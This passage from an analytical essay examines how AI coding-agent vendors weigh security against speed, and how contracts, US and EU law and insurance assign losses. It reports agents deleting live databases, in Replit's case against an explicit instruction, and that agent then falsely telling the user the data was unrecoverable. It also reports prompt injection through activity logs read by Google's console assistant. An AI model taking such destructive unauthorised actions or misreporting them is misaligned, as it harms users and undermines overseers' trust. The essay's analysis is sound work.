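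AWS still gave Kiro an engineer's full permissions without requiring a second approval. Cost-shifting can't explain that choice. AWS may have missed the risk, although its employees called the outages foreseeable. Or it may have seen the risk and accepted an occasional small failure in exchange for faster work.

That second possibility can be reasonable. If a hypothetical department makes 1,000 changes to live systems each week, and a second engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 167 hours a week, or nearly 8,700 hours a year. A company could sensibly decide not to spend that time to prevent a few hours' loss of a cost report, but it would be hard to justify applying the same rule to the checkout page of Amazon's shop.

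Even when an agent's mistake harms only the company using it, the people who benefit from the agent may not be the ones who deal with the harm. An engineer who lets an agent work alone saves an afternoon, but other teams lose time if it goes wrong. The manager responsible for getting people to use Kiro may not be responsible for keeping Cost Explorer running. The same problem arises when a developer turns off prompts and leaves the employer to deal with a leak.

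Amazon both uses Kiro and sells it, and its response differed between the two roles. For its own systems, it added a mandatory check by a second person. For customers, it stressed that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". The safeguards Amazon listed after December changed its own working practices, and it announced no change to Kiro's defaults alongside them. AWS couldn't require a second reviewer for everyone, because many customers have no second engineer. But it could require extra confirmation before Kiro deletes a live environment, which would help even someone working alone.

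In a similar accident outside Amazon, the vendor and the customer were separate, and the customer bore the loss. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live site as safe to delete, and it destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent".

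In both cases, an agent deleted a live system after a configuration mistake made that possible. AWS could change its own approval rules the next day. Anthropic lost nothing directly from Grigorev's accident, and the recovery work was left to him and AWS, which hadn't made the agent. The accident shows that a cloud provider may have to help fix mistakes made by another company's agent. It doesn't show that Anthropic was careless, since Claude Code has settings that make the agent ask first.

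### Pressure to use Amazon's own tools

In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon told its engineers in a memo that it would not support additional AI development tools from other companies. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), Amazon said in the memo that it used the engineers' feedback to "aggressively" improve its own products. This makes commercial sense because thousands of demanding users can find problems before customers do, but it also means that some testing happens on systems customers depend on.

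Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees by how much they used it, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Some employees gave agents unnecessary work to raise their scores. Amazon later shut the ranking down, saying it had achieved its purpose, but employees told 404 Media they suspected it was too easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. One of these employees had cheated after a manager complained about their low AI use.

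A target like this rewards engineers for handing work to an agent, whether or not the task suits one. It also makes high use inside Amazon weaker evidence of demand, since employees may have been responding to what managers measured. But nobody has shown that the engineer in the Cost Explorer case was trying to meet a target. The engineer may have thought that Kiro would fix the problem faster.

Amazon was under the same pressures when its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. For six hours, one of them stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg,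 2026).

Amazon may have made the deletion to protect the reputation of tools it sells, or because someone checked the incidents and found that the draft was wrong. Amazon's public account supports the second explanation. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

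Amazon's rebuttal doesn't settle the matter, because it mainly concerned recent incidents, while the draft described a pattern over several months. Dave Treadwell, who ran the shopping site's infrastructure, had also written to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Treadwell's plan still fits the earlier calculation, in which slower review is worthwhile only where a failure would be expensive.

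The wiki incident also shows a limit of restricting an agent's access. The agent only gave advice, which a person carried out, so narrower permissions for the agent would not have helped. Better limits on what any one person could change might have helped, since Amazon said its systems let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have".

More review also requires more reviewers. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In Last Week in AWS, Quinn mocked the company for relying on peer review after laying off the people who could do it. Many of those who left in October were middle managers, so the cuts may not have removed many reviewers. But if the remaining engineers have to check more changes in less time, they could start approving them automatically, as developers do after seeing many approval prompts in a day.

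### Google Cloud and Azure

Most of Amazon's problems with agents have occurred in editors, terminals and build systems rather than in the AWS console. An assistant inside a console should be easier to control because the provider runs it on its own servers, checks each request against the customer's permission settings and can record what it does. But the assistant still has to read material that strangers can influence.

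In 2025, the security company Tenable reported a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's console assistant. An outsider could put hostile text into a customer's activity logs, and Gemini would read it when the customer asked for an explanation of that entry. The outsider needed no access to the customer's Google Cloud account, because public websites routinely log details that visitors send. Google fixed the flaw after Tenable reported it.

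This looks more like a missed risk than a deliberate choice to give broad access. Logs have always contained text from strangers, which was harmless while only people read them. Adding an agent made that text dangerous, as it did with the old editor features in IDEsaster. This happened in a product whose maker had strong commercial reasons to protect it.

Tenable's finding was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have lost data through it. That makes it more like the Amazon Q MCP flaw than the Cost Explorer interruption, in which a live system failed. A console assistant that mainly explains and recommends also leaves the last step to a person, although that person may follow a bad recommendation, as the Amazon engineer did.

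A provider can design its console cautiously and still expose customers through the connectors it offers to agents outside the console. One such connector, Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service companies use to plan software, store code and run builds, had a security flaw in 2026.

A tool built to find security problems can also introduce one. In September 2026, AWS announced a flaw in the plugin for its Security Agent, which reviews customers' code. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026), the flaw might have let an attacker obtain a private copy of the code under review, along with any credentials in it. The agent needs to see much of a company's systems to examine them properly, which makes its data valuable to steal.

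### Do cloud providers set tighter defaults?

A cloud provider has more to lose than a company that sells only an editor. If customers stopped trusting AWS with their servers, Amazon would lose far more than it earns from Amazon Q. If vendors' incentives matter, one would expect cloud providers to give agents less access by default and require approval more often.

Microsoft offers the best support for the idea that the special risks of a cloud business make a vendor more cautious. Its Azure assistant requires approval, and its SRE Agent has a separate identity. But Microsoft's Copilot also asks before running risky commands in VS Code, so this caution may come from the company's general habits instead.

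AWS fits the prediction less well because its console assistant had broad access and Amazon Q took actions in editors without confirmation. Google also has a large cloud business to protect, but it launched Antigravity with looser approval settings than Copilot's preview had.

Repair times also support the idea that a provider's own exposure matters. AWS took two days to secure a library used by its console, 22 days to stop Amazon Q from starting a project's servers, and 83 days to fix the misleading prompt that Wiz reported to six vendors. The more directly a flaw threatened AWS's main business, the faster AWS fixed it. But these are only three cases, and the repairs weren't equally difficult. Correcting a loosely written restriction may take minutes, while changing how an agent asks for approval in several editors requires design and testing.

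The size of a vendor's cloud business may matter less than whose systems its agent can damage. An agent in an editor mostly endangers the customer's machine and accounts, even when Amazon or Google made it. After Kiro damaged one of AWS's own live systems, AWS made a second person's approval mandatory there, while Amazon Q's users got a new prompt that they have to judge for themselves.

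## Who pays when an agent causes damage?

In the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon both made the agent and owned the system that failed. More often, one company makes the agent and another owns the system. Their contract then determines who pays, unless a law overrides it or one of them has insurance. If vendors are shifting costs to customers, we would expect customers to bear most of the losses, and vendors to become more careful when the law makes them pay.

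### What vendors promise

Vendors usually have one contract for individuals and another for businesses, so a professional developer who buys a personal plan may get consumer terms. Anthropic, for example, applies its consumer terms to anyone who uses Claude Code through a Pro or Max plan.

The table compares Anysphere's *Terms of Service* and *Master Services Agreement* for Cursor, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*, and GitHub's *Terms of Service* for individuals.

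| Contract | Most the vendor will pay | Does the vendor pay for lost data? | Does it defend the customer against copyright claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, individual | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Not if the user let code run automatically | No |
| Cursor, business | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, individual | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No | No |
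| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | No | Yes, for paid use |
| GitHub, individual | No figure | No | No |

All three vendors sell to individuals "as is", meaning without a promise that the product works. Anysphere warrants to business customers that Cursor will work substantially as documented, and that the company will make commercially reasonable efforts to keep malicious code out of the service. If the documentation said the agent would ask for confirmation before deleting files, and the agent didn't ask, a business customer could argue that Anysphere had broken its warranty. Anthropic promises its business customers only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules.

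Vendors also make customers responsible for checking what agents do. Under terms that took effect in October 2025, Anthropic holds individual users responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems, and tells them not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Ten months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers, so most actions now happen without the user approving them first. Someone who uses Claude Code with its default settings can often check an action only afterwards, which is too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

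Other vendors divide responsibility similarly. GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate any output before using it. Google tells Antigravity users that they are "solely responsible" for the agent's actions and for authorising its access to data. AWS's *Customer Agreement* makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not the customer authorised it, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. An agent that inherits a customer's permissions acts under that customer's account, so the customer is normally responsible for its mistakes too.

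Under Anysphere's terms, a user who lets Cursor run code without confirmation assumes all the risks. The clause names outages, data loss and security vulnerabilities, and it applies to large companies as well as individuals.

Some vendors have put more of the risk on users as agents have become more capable. In June 2025, Anysphere added a warning that users bear all the risks of using the AI's suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). A January 2026 version of Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* made customers responsible for deciding when a person should review the agent's output. By June, its *Master Services Agreement* also disclaimed all liability for what happens when a customer accepts output or fails to review it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has told customers that it changed its terms to clarify who is responsible when an AI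 tool, including one made by someone else, acts on their account.

The cost-shifting explanation predicts these changes, but they don't show that any vendor reviewed its agent less, because a careful vendor would also want to clarify responsibility once its product could delete things.

An individual can end up owing the vendor money. Anthropic requires consumers to cover its losses, including legal fees, from claims related to their use of Claude's actions. GitHub has a similar rule for anything an individual builds with Copilot's output. Neither states a limit on this liability. Anysphere's requirement is narrower and mainly covers misuse, breaches of its terms and users' own inputs.

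### Less review for previews

Vendors rarely say how much security review a feature gets, but GitHub tells individual users in its contract that previews "are not subject to the same security measures and auditing" as the rest of its service. GitHub first released Copilot's agent mode as a preview. The contract shows that GitHub considers it acceptable to release software to the public before reviewing it fully, but it doesn't show which checks GitHub skipped for agent mode.

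Vendors also limit their liability for previews. GitHub's *Terms for Additional Products and Features* (2026) caps the company's liability at $500 for customers whose main contract doesn't cover previews. Anysphere accepts no liability for Cursor previews. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bars customers from using most such products commercially or in production, so if a preview deleted a customer's live database, the customer might be the one in breach of contract.

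A preview can be a responsible way to learn from volunteers who understand the risk. It works less well for an agent with access to everything on a developer's machine, because the damage can reach the employer's customers, who haven't volunteered.

### Copyright but not security

Vendors willingly accept liability for copyright claims. If someone sues a paying business customer over code an agent wrote, the vendor will usually defend the customer and pay any damages. AWS's *Service Terms* provide this for the paid versions of Amazon Q and Kiro, and AWS's usual limit on damages doesn't apply. Anysphere and Anthropic also exempt this protection from their liability caps. None of the three offers customers the same protection if an agent leaks someone's data.

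In August 2026, AWS extended its protection to the AWS Security Agent, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. A customer can therefore get help from AWS if the agent's output infringes a copyright. The following month, AWS announced the flaw that might have exposed customers' code and credentials, a loss this protection doesn't cover.

Vendors have some good reasons for treating the two risks differently. The vendor or its model supplier chose the training data, so customers can't do much to prevent infringement, but they can do a lot to limit the harm from a deleted database, for example by keeping backups or giving the agent a restricted account. If the vendor paid for every deletion, some customers would take fewer precautions. The vendor might also have to pay enormous sums, because one flaw may affect every customer on the same day.

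Those reasons don't justify excluding security damage completely. AWS refuses to pay a copyright claim if the customer interfered with its filters or failed to turn them on. A vendor could, for example, promise to pay for security damage if the customer had left approval prompts on and a flaw let the agent bypass them. The customer would still have a reason to be careful, and the vendor would have a stronger reason to test its prompts.

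Business customers seem to have obtained the copyright protection by asking for it. Microsoft introduced its version for Copilot in September 2023, when companies were worried about lawsuits over AI-generated code. In July 2025, GitHub extended uncapped protection against third-party claims to previews for customers with corporate contracts, but not for individuals. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) says the change was meant to make it easier for those customers to try new features. Vendors will evidently accept liability when it helps them sell to large companies, so the lack of similar protection for security suggests that buyers haven't insisted on it or that vendors consider it too expensive to offer.

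### A deleted production database

Suppose a Cursor agent deletes a small company's production database. Engineers spend $30,000 worth of time rebuilding it, and the company loses $20,000 in sales (both figures are invented).

If the owner has an individual plan at $20 a month, Anysphere would owe at most six months' fees, which is $120, or 0.24% of the loss. The owner would first have to show that Anysphere was legally at fault, which is difficult for a product sold "as is". If the owner had turned on automatic execution, they would probably recover nothing. In either case, a lawyer would cost more than $120.

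Suppose instead that the company has a business contract with 100 users at $40 a month. Anysphere's liability would be capped at $48,000, almost the whole loss. But Anysphere also excludes lost data, revenue and profits, so the company couldn't recover the $20,000 in lost sales. It could argue that its engineers' time is a separate, direct cost, but Anysphere could reply that this is the cost of losing data. At best, the company would recover $30,000, and only if it could show that Cursor hadn't worked as documented. With automatic execution turned on, the company would probably get nothing in this case either.

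The cap depends on the size of the customer's bill, not on how much damage the agent can do. A five-person company on the same plan would have a cap of $2,400, though its database might be just as valuable.

Anysphere's exception for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, removes the cap on what a business customer can recover, but it doesn't apply to the separate exclusion for lost data. A court might refuse to apply that exclusion to very bad conduct, but the customer would have to sue to find out.

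Anysphere promises to defend business customers only against intellectual property claims, so it won't defend the company if the company's own customers sue over their lost records. Businesses also can't easily share the cost of suing the vendor, because Anysphere and Anthropic both require business customers to give up class actions, the usual way to recover many small losses at once. Anthropic also sends disputes to private arbitration.

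Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. An individually agreed order form takes precedence over Anysphere's standard business terms, so a bank might obtain a higher liability cap. Because such agreements are usually confidential, the published terms may understate what vendors owe their biggest customers.

### What Replit's customer lost

Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds and runs software for the user. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. The agent deleted his production database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered himself.

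Lemkin described all this on X as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised there within days, called the deletion unacceptable, and promised a refund and an investigation. He also said Replit had started separating development databases from live ones, which would leave an agent working on new code with no direct route to a customer's live data.

Replit took responsibility for the agent's mistake but bore only part of the loss. A refund returns what the customer paid for the service. The Register reported at the time that Lemkin had spent $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. Masad didn't publicly offer compensation for days of lost work. If Lemkin hadn't been able to restore the database, the gap between the refund and his loss would have been much larger.

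The new separation between databases was more valuable than the refund because it protected other customers too. Software companies had used this precaution for decades, and Replit could have built it before release. Replit may have left it out because it thought beginners would find two databases confusing, or because it didn't expect the agent to ignore an instruction.

Lemkin blamed the vendor and had a large audience. An ordinary subscriber who complained to customer support might not have received a reply from the chief executive, let alone a change to the product. Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, blamed himself when Claude Code deleted his database.

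### United States law

American customers can try to sue for negligence by arguing that the vendor didn't take reasonable care, but courts in most states make this difficult when the loss is only financial. If the two sides have a contract, courts generally expect the customer to rely on it, including its cap on liability.

Third parties haven't agreed to the cap, but they may still be unable to recover lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses couldn't recover income they lost because of a huge gas leak, since the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. A shop that closes for a day because an agent broke its supplier's ordering system might be unable to recover its losses for the same reason.

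The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, also lets a seller disclaim the usual unwritten warranties if the disclaimer is conspicuous. This is why so many contracts have paragraphs in capital letters. Courts disagree about how far the code applies to software subscriptions, but they usually enforce clear liability limits in contracts between businesses.

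Liability limits have exceptions for serious misconduct. California's Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though businesses can still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. A customer would therefore have to show much more than a flaw. A vendor's written rejection of a security report might help the customer, because it would prove that the vendor knew about the behaviour and chose to leave it. Narrowing a threat model saves a vendor work, but it could also create this kind of evidence.

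Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as a customer, was partly to blame. Amazon's "user error" account of the Cost Explorer interruption is the kind of argument that AB 316 allows.

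Two better-known state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027), concern severe risks from the most advanced AI models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The laws have little to do with developer tools, and neither sets rules for which files a coding agent may open.

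### European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is stricter. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Vendors can't exclude this liability by contract.

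A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vendors would find it hard to use this defence for prompt injection, which they have discussed publicly for years.

However, the directive leaves out most of the losses that developer tools cause. Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use for work even part of the time. A freelance developer could therefore claim for a laptop used for both work and games, but not for a client database stored on it. People also can't claim for lost money or privacy alone, so a leaked password isn't enough.

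Product liability law could help third parties. If an agent wiped the servers of a photo-sharing service, people who lost their family pictures might have a claim against the agent's maker, even if they had never heard of the company. No contract between the maker and the photo service could take that claim away. They would still have to prove that the agent was defective, which could be hard if the photo service had switched off its approval prompts.

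The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) regulates security directly. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe security incident has affected it. They must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products already on the market.

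The duty would probably have changed AWS's response to the destructive instruction in Amazon Q. Distributing malicious code to customers fits the act's description of a severe incident, so AWS would have had to warn the authorities within a day and also tell users. In 2025, it waited nearly five days after the fix. But the duty wouldn't cover most of the flaws researchers reported, such as the misleading approval prompts, because nobody is known to have exploited them.

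The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make the default settings secure, and publish information about flaws they have fixed. A regulator could then ask whether an editor that ships with its folder-trust check turned off is secure by default, and the vendor's own threat model wouldn't settle the question. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so a customer whose database was deleted gets nothing from them.

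The act covers cloud services only in part. It applies to an editor or command-line tool, and to any online processing that the maker provides and the tool needs to work. A cloud console that customers use only through a browser generally falls under the NIS2 Directive instead, which deals with how the provider manages security across its organisation. The same company's agent could therefore be subject to product rules in an editor but organisational rules in a console, even though the console agent may be able to do more damage.

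The two product laws reinforce each other. If a maker breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent a particular kind of harm, a court hearing a Product Liability Directive claim must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. From late 2027, this could make claims much easier for private individuals, but still not for companies.

### Will insurance pay?

The standard American general-liability policy wouldn't cover a company for a lost database, because it has excluded the loss of electronic data since long before AI agents existed. Insurers have now also added exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional clauses that remove cover for harm arising from generative AI.

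Other insurers have gone further. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities related to AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, including in products a company sells. AIG said then that it had no plans to use its exclusions.

Cyber insurance and professional-liability insurance are more likely to cover the damage. Cyber policies often pay to restore data after a break-in, and some also cover accidental system failures. An agent that deletes a database with its user's permission doesn't clearly fit either category, so whether the insurer pays could depend on a definition written before agents were common.

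Insurance exclusions leave more of the loss with whoever suffers it, usually the customer. They also weaken a possible source of pressure on vendors, because an insurer that covers a risk has a reason to inspect it. An insurer could require backups or a sandbox, and charge more for agents with a poor record. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, offers to audit agents against its own standard and insure those that pass. If large customers started requiring such policies, vendors would have to show their test results to an outsider. There is little evidence so far that insurance has changed how vendors review coding agents.

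### Has liability changed security review?

There is no good evidence yet that a change in liability made a vendor review an agent for longer or give it less access, because the new laws are too recent. AB 316 has been in force for less than a year, the EU's reporting duty began in September, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't yet apply. AWS started assigning CVE numbers to more flaws in its agents in 2026, before the reporting duty took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, or reacting to criticism of how it handled the Amazon Q incident.

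Evidence from other areas suggests that such rules can have an effect. The British banks in Anderson's example became careless when customers had to prove them wrong. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states that adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. The effect was modest, but the laws only required companies to tell people about a breach, without making them pay for it.

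AWS, Google and Anysphere fixed the misleading approval prompt within about three months, though their contracts left them owing customers very little. If contracts were all that mattered, vendors would have almost no reason to fix anything. With the numbers in the earlier model of review time, a vendor that bore 0.24% of the damage wouldn't review its agent at all. The fixes therefore don't fit a simple version of the cost-shifting explanation, and something other than legal liability must have motivated them.

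### Reputation and large customers

Damage to a vendor's reputation can cost it far more than its contractual liability. If a company with $1 billion in annual revenue loses 1% of its business after a bad incident, its revenue falls by $10 million a year. It would have to pay the $120 cap to more than 83,000 subscribers to lose as much. Developers can switch tools within months, so a vendor has good reason to avoid a story like Lemkin's.

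Replit separated its databases, AWS corrected its statement about Amazon Q, and Google referred Mindgard's report to its product team, each after someone had published the problem. Fear of embarrassment may also lead vendors to test more before release, but outsiders rarely see those tests, so this effect is hard to measure.

Reputation depends on customers being able to compare products, and some vendors restrict that in their contracts. Anysphere forbids its customers to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" Cursor, or to share benchmark results unless they include everything others need to repeat the test. The condition on benchmarks is reasonable in itself. Cognition bans customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information. A customer who discovers that one agent resists hostile text better than another may therefore not be free to say so. Independent researchers still publish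 flaws, and Cursor has fixed many of them, but these rules discourage the people who use the products most from testing them and reporting what they find.

Business customers can ask for information privately. Anthropic, for example, gives them access to SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. Such a report can show that Anthropic restricts its employees' access to customer data, but it isn't designed to show whether Claude Code will follow an instruction hidden in a source file.

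Large customers have clearly influenced vendors. They got copyright protection, administrative controls and extra time before auto mode became their default, all of which help the customers that negotiated them. Safer default settings would help everyone, including individuals who have no contract to negotiate, but a company that can set its own controls has little reason to press for better defaults.

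People outside the contract have the least influence. The executives in Lemkin's database hadn't chosen Replit or agreed to its terms, and they couldn't punish it by switching to a rival. If the agent had leaked their records instead of deleting them, a refund to Lemkin would not have compensated the executives.
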